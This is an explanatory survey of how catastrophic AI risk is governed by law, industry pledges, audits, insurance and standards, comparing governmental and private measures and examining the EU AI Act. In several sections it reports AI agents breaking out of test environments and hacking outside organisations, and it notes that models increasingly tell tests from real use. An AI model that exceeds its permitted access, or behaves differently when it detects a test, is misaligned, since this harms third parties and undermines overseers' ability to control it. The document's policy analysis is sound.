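# Governing catastrophic AI risk without formal regulation: industry and civil-society measures and the limits of law

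## Catastrophic AI risk and the ways to govern it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence will cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments can try to reduce this risk with binding law. Companies, auditors, insurers and campaigners can try to reduce it without legislation, through measures such as published safety policies, public pledges, industry standards and outside audits. Governments, developers and campaigners disagree about how much these measures can achieve, and the disagreement sharpened in the second half of 2026.

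### What the risk consists of

AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI system to do deliberate harm on a scale they could not manage without it. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the usual examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, states that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the need for materials still holds novices back. In cybersecurity, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. The report does not settle whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

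The other route to catastrophe is loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues describe it as AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

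Definitions of catastrophic AI risk differ on borderline cases. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or can substantially help to develop another system that does. A system also counts if someone could modify it to do either, so a model that looks harmless as sold may still qualify. The term excludes job losses, biased decisions and online fraud, which are serious harms, because societies can usually observe them, debate them and correct course.

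A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the group changes as the technology advances. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the clearest examples of frontier developers, while Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI work at or near the same level. The group is small partly because entry is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

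### Regulation, governance, hard law and soft law

Governance is the broadest term in this debate. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding rule-breakers to account. Speed limits and driving tests govern road traffic, for example, and so do insurers' premiums and the habits of other drivers.

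Formal regulation is narrower. It consists of rules that a public authority makes, that bind people whether or not they agree, and that a state can enforce. Under food law, for example, an inspector can close a dirty restaurant kitchen even if the owner never accepted the hygiene rules.

Hard law means legally binding rules, including statutes and treaties. A building code becomes hard law when a city adopts it, and an owner who ignores it may be barred from occupying the building. Soft law creates expectations without direct legal force. Governments write a good deal of soft law, such as a health ministry's advice on how much salt to eat.

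Private governance is governing done outside formal government. In the United States, for example, a film-industry association rates films by age and cinemas enforce the ratings, though no statute requires either to do so. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, treat private governance as part of soft law. They use "self-regulation" to mean a firm or an industry setting its own standards, either because no law covers the matter or to help members meet or exceed what the law requires.

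Governance arrangements often mix these forms. Insurance is a tool of private governance, as Ball points out, but it is also a heavily regulated industry. Classifying such cases depends on who writes a rule, who checks compliance and who enforces it.

### Why this risk is hard for any governor

Most safety rules were written in response to accidents. A boiler exploded or an aircraft crashed, an inquiry found the cause, and a new rule followed. This method works only if society survives the first failure and can learn from it, which might not be possible after an engineered epidemic or with an AI system beyond anyone's control.

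A smaller kind of irreversibility already exists because some developers release "open-weight" models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and cannot recall them afterwards. *The Closing Window* adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few. A government may therefore be able to find and inspect the training facilities but have little hope of finding every cluster that runs a model. The paper acknowledges that this difference reflects present methods and could shrink.

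These are reasons to act early, when the evidence is thinnest. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Company safety teams and insurers face it as much as parliaments do.

Catastrophic AI risk is also what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, as when factory smoke harms the neighbours. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that firms collect the private gains from frontier development but do not factor the possible cost of a catastrophe into their decisions about what to release or how fast to scale up. The threat of lawsuits ordinarily corrects some of this, but it weakens once the damage exceeds what any company could pay.

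An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, argued that a developer whose system caused human extinction would never face a legal claim. The contributor concluded that "privatized profits but socialized harms" push every developer to rush ahead and spend too little on safety. This is one person's argument, and it needs a qualification, since a company's owners and staff would be among the victims. The contributor acknowledged this and noted that recklessness at any one developer threatens the employees of all the others, which means a company cannot make itself safe through its own restraint alone.

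*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) examines models that a company uses only internally. Regulators cannot independently find out which of these systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. According to the paper, an authority with the power to demand information must first know whom to ask, and it does not know this when a system is purely internal. Laws in California and New York partly address this problem by requiring large frontier developers to file confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use, though regulators still rely on what the developers choose to write.

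Like regulators, the public knows less about AI systems than the companies that build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns of this gap between the public and those with privileged access to company data, and recommends independent assessment partly because of it. The developers' own knowledge is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An outside auditor may therefore depend on a company for information that the company itself only partly has.

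### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had accessed external systems during tests. On 5 August, Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another organisation. This was the third case in recent weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases by the end of September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

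An agent that enters an off-limits system is far less dangerous than one that nobody can bring back under control. But the developers had not intended these intrusions, which harmed outside companies that had never agreed to take part in a test. Much of what the public knows about this harm comes from the developers' own statements.

Political leaders took notice, including Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. He drew a comparison with the arms industry, saying the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, from the Norwegian news agency NTB, 16 September 2026).

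Five days later Støre was the first signatory of a joint statement, which appeared as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed it at its launch, together with the president of the European Commission. A day afterwards Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The signatories said that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and they made three requests:

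- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

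The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing but did not say who would make it compulsory or what would happen to a company that refused. The statement is not binding, so it is soft law, though it points towards hard law. It also lacked the countries that matter most. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

A week later, the US government instead chose a voluntary White House accord, which six companies signed and which created no new regulatory requirements. Some of the absent governments then moved closer to the September group. The United Kingdom, France and Japan joined six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, in the 9 November *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The companies promised to disclose known risks and to keep the means of shutting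 down models within their control. All the signatories agreed to share information about incidents and to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the declaration provides no penalty for failing to meet those standards. The United States, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

### The two positions

Supporters of private measures start from how little anyone knows about AI safety and policy. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, argues that nobody yet has a formal way to evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, or can state the goals of AI policy in more than vague terms, so the first set of rules will probably be wrong and need rewriting quickly. Governments are bad at this because free societies deliberately make it hard for them to change the rules at will, since they can seize property and imprison people. A private body has no such powers and can experiment more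 safely, with help from the people who understand the systems best, and legislators can later write into law whatever has worked. Hemphill and Longstreet add that soft law can cross borders, and that organisations can revise it much faster than formal regulation, which eases the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a similar case in September 2026, arguing that industry practices that evolve alongside government oversight could deal with cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom".

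Their opponents argue that a company that earns money by releasing a model, and loses ground to rivals by waiting, should not decide whether the model is safe. Even a company that means its promises competes with others that may not. A company that can tighten its own rules in a week can also loosen them that quickly, and Hemphill and Longstreet, who favour private governance, concede that soft law lacks effective enforcement. These opponents conclude that protection is the state's job. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI leaders, calls the safety of citizens a government's first responsibility and describes the gap in governance as a growing crisis. When Ball's essay compared much of AI policy to a crew on its way to Mars debating environmental permits, a reader commented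 that permits would quickly become a priority if somebody were about to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water supply.

The two camps are closer on the role of the state than this suggests. Ball calls the trust that private governance requires a real risk, and wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies. President Trump's view, as Mascellino reported it, is more extreme. He thinks AI firms should police themselves under an accord that binds them morally. The more moderate voices disagree about whether a power to compel should exist before anyone has shown how best to use it. The answer depends heavily on irreversibility, because the case for experiment is strong if society is likely to survive the first serious failure and be able to study it, but much weaker if society might not survive it.

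## How to tell governmental from non-governmental measures

The word "voluntary" covers both a company's internal safety policy and a pledge that its chief executive signs at the White House. "Regulation" is almost as loose, since some laws leave most of the checking to the companies they govern. Four questions sort these measures more reliably than the labels do:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who decides whether the rule binds a particular company?
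3. Who checks compliance?
4. Who can punish a breach?

The answer to each question may be public, such as a legislature or a regulator, or private, such as a company, an auditor or a campaign group. Food hygiene law is public on all four. A legislature writes it and applies it to every restaurant, an inspector visits, and a court can impose a fine. A safety framework, the policy in which a developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, is private on all four unless a law requires it. Many other measures are public on one question and private on another.

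### Where the answers come apart

Private bodies can help write the rules even when the measure is a statute. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems but leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that this leaves political choices to a process that lacks the legislature's democratic authority.

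The second question is about the legal right to refuse, which may mean little in practice. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) studied private schemes on labour, human rights and the environment. They found that companies often follow norms no law requires because customers, campaigners or an industry association leave them little choice.

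People often treat checking and punishing as one task, though different bodies may do them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it sit in different hands, with no structure connecting them. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn, but they cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. These promises change who checks but not who can punish.

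A private party could also hold the power to stop an AI system. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to first publish who can stop a system, and later sign contracts that give an outsider that power. Such a contract would be binding without a new statute, although Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a law would eventually be needed to make the arrangement last.

With some measures, nobody can punish a breach. For example, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, and its first trends report drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The institute designs and runs its own tests, but developers decide whether to give it access before release. Rost points out that the institute cannot require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe.

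Abbott and Snidal observe that no scheme is entirely private, because the companies and the scheme itself are legal entities that operate under state law. If this background law counted, every measure would be partly governmental and the distinction would be useless, so the four questions concern only powers over the rule in question. For example, a court that enforces a golf club's membership contract does not turn the club into a public body.

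### Ten measures put to the test

The table shows the usual form of ten measures. The last column classifies each measure by who writes the rule, who checks compliance and who can punish a breach. A measure is governmental if public bodies do all three, non-governmental if private parties do, and hybrid if the two share the work.

| Measure | Who writes the rule? | Who decides whether it binds a company? | Who checks? | Who can punish? | Class |
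|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Legislature | Regulator, often using company reports | Regulator or court | Governmental |
| Government purchasing condition | Government buyer | The company, by bidding | Government buyer | Government buyer, by ending the contract | Governmental |
| Standard cited in law | Private standards body | Legislature | Regulator or outside assessor | Regulator or court | Hybrid |
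| Legally required private audit | Legislature, sometimes with a professional body | Legislature | Private auditor | Regulator or court | Hybrid |
| Pledge signed at the White House | Officials and companies | The company, by signing | Mostly the company | Nobody, under the pledge itself | Hybrid |
| Voluntary technical standard | Private standards body | The company, sometimes under pressure from customers | The company or a certifier it hires | Certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | Non-governmental |
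| Industry standards body | Member companies | The company, by joining | The body's staff | The body, by fining or expelling a member | Non-governmental |
| Liability insurance | Insurer | The company, by buying cover | Insurer | Insurer, by raising the price or refusing a claim | Non-governmental |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company | The company and evaluators it invites | The company's management | Non-governmental |
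| Campaign | Campaigners | The company, by giving in | Campaigners and journalists | Customers and staff, by leaving | Non-governmental |

One statute can contain both governmental and hybrid measures. Rost notes that the AI Act relies heavily on developers to assess their own high-risk systems. Those rules are still governmental, just as income tax is a government measure even though people fill in their own returns. A measure becomes hybrid when the law gives the judgement to an outside private body. The AI Act does this for biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, which an independent assessor must examine.

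A survey should therefore classify individual measures rather than whole documents. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) breaks down five American proposals by why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. One of them, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, came from three civil-society organisations, but it assigns work to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission, developers and independent auditors. Labelling it "civil society" would describe little more than who wrote it. Conversely, OpenAI wrote its 2023 plan for frontier risk at the British government's request, but the plan leaves nearly all the work to OpenAI's own teams, with some help from Microsoft and outside testers.

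Governmental measures include more than formal regulation. For example, a ministry can write safety terms into a purchasing contract, inspect the product and cancel the order. A developer that does not want the ministry's business can ignore those terms, but it cannot avoid formal regulation that way.

Changing a single cell can also move a measure to another class. If a legislature made liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers, the measure would become a hybrid, even though insurers would still set the terms and inspect the developers. A voluntary standard also becomes a hybrid when a government agency writes it.

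Hybrid measures vary widely in how enforceable they are. A regulator can use fines to enforce a standard cited in law, but a company that breaks a White House pledge faces no penalty under the pledge itself. Such pledges count as hybrid because the government helped write them. Rost notes that officials and company executives negotiated these commitments in 2023 without public deliberation or a vote in the legislature.

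### How scholars divide the field

Hemphill and Longstreet equate public governance with hard law and place private governance within soft law. This division works for the clearest cases, such as a criminal statute and a trade association's code of conduct, but it has no obvious place for the official guidance documents and general policy statements they mention.

They also describe a spectrum that runs from industries governed only by market forces to direct government ownership. The spectrum handles mixed cases better, which matters because the research they cite finds a mixture of industry rule-making and government oversight most promising. But it still gives each measure only one position, so it cannot show that the government writes the requirement for a legally required audit while a private body carries it out.

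In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball defines private governance more simply, as all governing outside formal government. This can include auditors, insurers and campaigners, and Ball insists that private governance need not mean governance by industry. Several private bodies could share the work or compete for it. The definition's weakness is that it covers both developers assessing their own work and independent bodies assessing it, a difference that matters a great deal for safety. Ball also wants government to oversee the private bodies, so the proposal is a hybrid by the four-question test.

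Abbott and Snidal draw a "governance triangle" with states at one corner, firms at another and non-governmental organisations at the third. They place each scheme by each group's share in running it, so a scheme that firms dominate sits near the firms' corner. The third corner also covers trade unions, student groups, socially responsible investors and all other private actors except the firms that the scheme is meant to restrain.

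The triangle has seven zones. Governments, firms and non-governmental organisations each dominate one zone, each pair shares control of another, and all three share control of the middle one. Gap's labour code for its suppliers and Responsible Care, which the chemical industry created after the Bhopal disaster, are in the firms' zone. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, is in the zone shared by firms and non-governmental organisations. The Kimberley Process against conflict diamonds is in the middle.

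This map shows clearly who takes part and who does not. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) used it to sort 13 schemes for governing online content in Europe. Four were joint efforts by states and firms, and only one involved all three groups. The gaps matter because, according to Abbott and Snidal, no group has everything that effective regulation requires. Non-governmental organisations may be independent, but they cannot put a rule into practice inside a company. Firms can do that and have the expertise, but their interest in profit means they are not independent.

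The triangle is much worse at showing whether a measure is binding. Abbott and Snidal put an Indian child-labour statute of 1938 in the same zone as Germany's Blue Angel, an environmental label that companies may choose to apply for. The state dominates both, but only the statute binds companies that don't want to take part. Each scheme also appears as a single point on the triangle, although different groups may write, check and enforce it. Abbott and Snidal acknowledge this and call the placements approximate.

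Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, places measures on two spectra instead of dividing them into governmental and non-governmental. One spectrum is the strength of monitoring and enforcement, and the other runs from private leadership to shared control. Schiff argues that disputes over self-regulation often contain an unstated dispute about how rigorous enforcement will be. Using two spectra makes it possible to describe a strict private body or a weak public one, but it gives no clear boundary between one class of measure and the next.

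### A comparison of six regimes

Rost's study applies the same criteria to public and private arrangements. It covers algorithms that estimate reoffending risk for American courts, the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, the UK AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The nuclear inspections serve as an analogy because people often propose them as a model for AI. The voluntary commitments include pledges made at the White House and at the Seoul summit, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

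Rost takes six criteria from political theory:

- **Legitimacy:** the arrangement gives public reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept.
- **Accountability:** an independent body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- **Corrigibility:** somebody outside can correct, restrict or halt the AI system.
- **Non-domination:** people whom a decision affects can effectively contest it.
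- **Subsidiarity:** authority lies at the lowest level that can use it effectively.
- **Institutional resilience:** the arrangement keeps working under stress and does not depend on a single part.

Each regime is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing on each criterion. The voluntary commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, with strained ratings on the other two. Rost credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required, but they write the standards, run the evaluations and interpret the results themselves. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways that outside observers said weakened several commitments, no external body could demand a justification.

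Among the other AI regimes, the Food and Drug Administration had one rating of strained or worse, the AI Act and the sentencing tools had three each, and the UK institute had four. The Food and Drug Administration and the UK institute are both government bodies, but their powers differ. The Food and Drug Administration can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation, and it rated strong on corrigibility. The UK institute has no such powers and failed on that criterion. It did worse there than the voluntary commitments, because a developer can halt its own model.

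These ratings are one person's judgement of six cases, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses. The study also cannot separate two explanations for why voluntary commitments did poorly. They cover the most capable models in the sample, which are perhaps the hardest to oversee, but the institutions around those models are also the weakest. Rost considers the commitments' voluntary nature at least as plausible a cause as the models' capability.

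Rost faults the commitments for lacking democratic authorisation, which a purely private measure could hardly have. None of the study's six criteria measures accidents prevented or dangerous releases delayed. The study is therefore good evidence that company pledges lack the safeguards expected of public authority, but much weaker evidence about how much the pledges reduce catastrophic risk.

### How a survey should arrange the subject

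Encyclopedia articles and policy surveys commonly define AI regulation as public-sector law and policy, but use the same heading for guidance from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, or the OECD, an organisation of governments. Readers need to know about this guidance, but could easily come away thinking that companies must obey it, when neither organisation can enforce it.

The most familiar approach is to sort measures by actor. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a large literature review, lists key actors such as developers, states, standards organisations and civil society, and treats the levers of governance separately. A list of actors helps a reader who wants to know what the Chinese government is doing, for example. But it has no single place for hybrid measures, since a legally required audit could appear under legislatures, auditors or companies.

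A measure can also look more binding than it is because a public body wrote it. The AI risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary and, as Ball notes, the institute has no regulatory powers. Yet *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the framework as an example of binding rules imposed by a public regulator. The paper is more helpful in its main proposal, which adds self-governing communities to the usual choice between market and state, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

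Sorting by legal force would avoid that mistake, because hard law and soft law would have separate headings. But the soft-law section would be very large, and it would put a declaration by 20 governments alongside one company's internal policy, with little to show how they differ.

A third option is to sort measures by what they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) takes this approach to international institutions, starting from objectives such as deterring destabilising uses of AI and then asking which bodies could meet them. This may be the best arrangement for a policymaker with a particular problem, since it groups a developer's own tests with those run by a government institute and those required by statute. But a reader may not notice which of these tests a company can decline.

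A general survey is best divided mainly by who can force a company to comply, with governmental measures first, hybrids second and non-governmental measures third. Readers then learn early what happens when a company no longer wants to comply, which is when a safety rule matters most. This division also separates the Food and Drug Administration from the UK institute, which belongs with the hybrids because its tests depend on the companies' cooperation.

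The power to compel can also determine whether a technique is usable. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, in each of four settings that differ in who holds authority and how that actor can secure compliance. It rates only three of the 80 combinations as structurally impossible, all of them under industry self-regulation. The same three mechanisms are possible in the other settings. This supports the claim only modestly, because the other 17 mechanisms are possible under self-regulation too.

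The survey should describe each measure in full once, in the part where its usual form belongs, and add a short cross-reference wherever a variant belongs in another part. For example, insurance would appear among the non-governmental measures, and the hybrid part would need only a sentence on compulsory insurance. Within each part, the survey could arrange measures by function. The description of each hybrid should begin with the answer to the fourth question, because hybrids include both enforceable standards and unenforceable pledges.

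The strongest objection is that formal powers can be a poor guide to real ones. Gorwa describes codes of conduct on hate speech and disinformation that technology companies agreed with the European Commission. The codes were not binding, but the companies understood that refusing might bring stricter legislation. Gorwa's map also places an industry forum against terrorist content in the firms' zone, although the forum grew partly out of government pressure. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that states still hold formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, and can use them without writing a rule. Formal powers can also overstate real ones. Rost reports that 14 of the EU's 27 member states missed the deadline for naming any national authority under the AI Act, and a law with nobody to enforce it may influence a company less than pressure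 from customers does.

This objection is largely right about influence, but influence is a poor basis for classification because outsiders can only estimate how much a company fears a future law. It is easier to look up who may impose a fine. Threats also change with governments. In January 2025 an executive order revoked federal AI safety requirements in the United States, which reduced the outside pressure on developers while the text of their 2023 pledges stayed the same. A survey that sorted pledges by the threat behind them might have to reclassify them after every election. It is better to classify a pledge by existing legal powers and to say in its description which law, if any, the companies hoped to avoid by signing.

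## Where formal rule-making falls short

Unlike a pledge, formal regulation can compel an unwilling company, but it has weaknesses, and AI has already exposed most of them. Some would affect any law on a fast-moving technology. Others come from how particular legislatures currently behave, and a different vote could remove them.

### Speed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and developers released several generations of models in between.

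| Date | Stage of the AI Act | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 (2020) is OpenAI's leading language model |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) have appeared |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) are on sale |
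| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin | OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) reason at length before answering |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | AI agents have broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations |

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants, which suited products that each did one job. ChatGPT had no single intended use, so legislators had to add new obligations while still negotiating the original ones.

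This delay is an example of the pacing problem, and political disagreement explains only part of it. About 32 months passed between the proposal and the political agreement, and about 32 more before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Final drafting, formal votes and grace periods took up the second 32 months. The grace periods give companies time to prepare and authorities time to hire. A legislature could shorten them, but without any grace period, companies would face penalties before they had a chance to comply.

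A faster legislature would still face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, companies built engines and refineries around leaded petrol long before governments phased it out. Collingridge's dilemma differs from the pacing problem because it concerns legislators' knowledge of which law to pass, not their speed in passing it.

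California's 2025 frontier AI law is meant to ease the dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law requires developers to disclose evidence about risks so that later policies can draw on it. This approach is sensible if there is time to pass a second law.

Legislatures can best address the slowness of lawmaking through delegation, setting the goal themselves and letting a regulator update the details. The AI Act does this when it allows the Commission to amend some technical thresholds without a new statute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports a similar approach, in which governments adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities change. But delegation moves power away from elected legislators, and courts may resist it. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading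 of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out what an AI regulator may decide.

### Wording

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what the law allows. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more to be decided when it is applied. Rules are predictable and easy to apply, but they go out of date and people can find ways around them. Standards can cover unforeseen cases, but a company may not learn what a standard required until a regulator or court decides.

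The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. A speed limit, for example, covers millions of similar journeys. Frontier AI involves a handful of companies doing things for the first time, which seems to favour standards. But legislators also want to tell developers in advance whether the law covers them, and they have mostly used a rule about computing power to do so.

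The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra precautions, if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Training compute was an attractive measure because it had tracked capability fairly well and developers can estimate it before training starts. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

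The usual estimate multiplies the number of a model's parameters, the adjustable values inside it, by the number of pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold for identifying the most capable systems. It then built R1 on V3 with comparatively little further training, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A model near the frontier of its day therefore fell below the threshold.

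The threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a model trained two years later could match one that needed 10²⁵ operations while using only an eighth as many, and the presumption would not apply to it.

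A developer can also get more out of a model after training ends by using more computation when the model runs, which adds nothing to the total that the law counts. Models such as o1 do better when they spend longer on a question, and a user can run many copies in parallel.

A good law can combine a rule, such as a compute threshold, with a standard. The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it, and allows the developer of a model above the threshold to argue that it does not pose such a risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favoured combining compute with other measures. The threshold then works as a first filter, which is probably the most it can do. But the Commission can only designate a smaller model if it knows enough about what that model can do.

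### Information

Companies hold most of the knowledge that regulators need, and much of the technical expertise. The intrusions of summer 2026, which the companies themselves disclosed, illustrate the problem this creates for regulators. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing.

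The Commission's AI Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Months after the intrusions, the regulator apparently could not tell from the companies' disclosures whether any victims were in the EU.

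The case also shows the advantage of public authority. An independent researcher who needs more detail from a company can only ask for it, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses a formal request or gives a misleading answer. *Trust but Verify* builds on this difference by leaving developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

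Inspectors could also work inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons during production, while outside researchers usually examine AI after something has gone wrong. It recommends placing dedicated examiners at AI developers, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It also recommends that government agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months.

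Resident examiners would see decisions that never appear in a report. But they would need skills that developers pay very well for, and they could come to share the outlook of the people they work beside every day. They also could not learn from the company what it does not know itself.

### Reach

A state's authority mostly ends at its border. The EU's AI Act reaches further by covering AI offered on the European market, so an American developer that wants European customers must comply. But the developer can stay out of that market instead. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that handles images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Keeping a consumer product out of Europe protects Europeans from its dangers, but keeping an AI model out does much less to protect them from a catastrophe, because an engineered virus or an uncontrolled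 AI agent could still cross the border.

Laws that apply when a model is sold are especially poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face intrusion began during internal cybersecurity tests, for which the company had reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. The danger arose before anyone had decided whether those abilities were fit for customers.

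The first serious dispute over the AI Act's reach is about whether it covers two incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the plan thought the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned that reading in October because both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

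The text of the Act gives some support to each side. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from development as well as from sale or use. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it did not apply inside the laboratory. A company could answer that it ran a simulated test, and that an accidental escape does not turn a simulation into a real-world trial. Much may also depend on whether the model under test was already on sale. The Commission's reading seems to fit the purpose of the duty better, but the exclusion is broad and a court could easily disagree.

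If the exemption does cover these incidents, the EU could amend it. A government has more direct control over developers that work in its territory. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) reports that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in that state, and a Californian law can govern what happens in their laboratories whether or not they sell anything. Neither California nor the EU can do the same for a laboratory in Hangzhou, and only agreements between countries could close that gap.

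### Penalties that come too late

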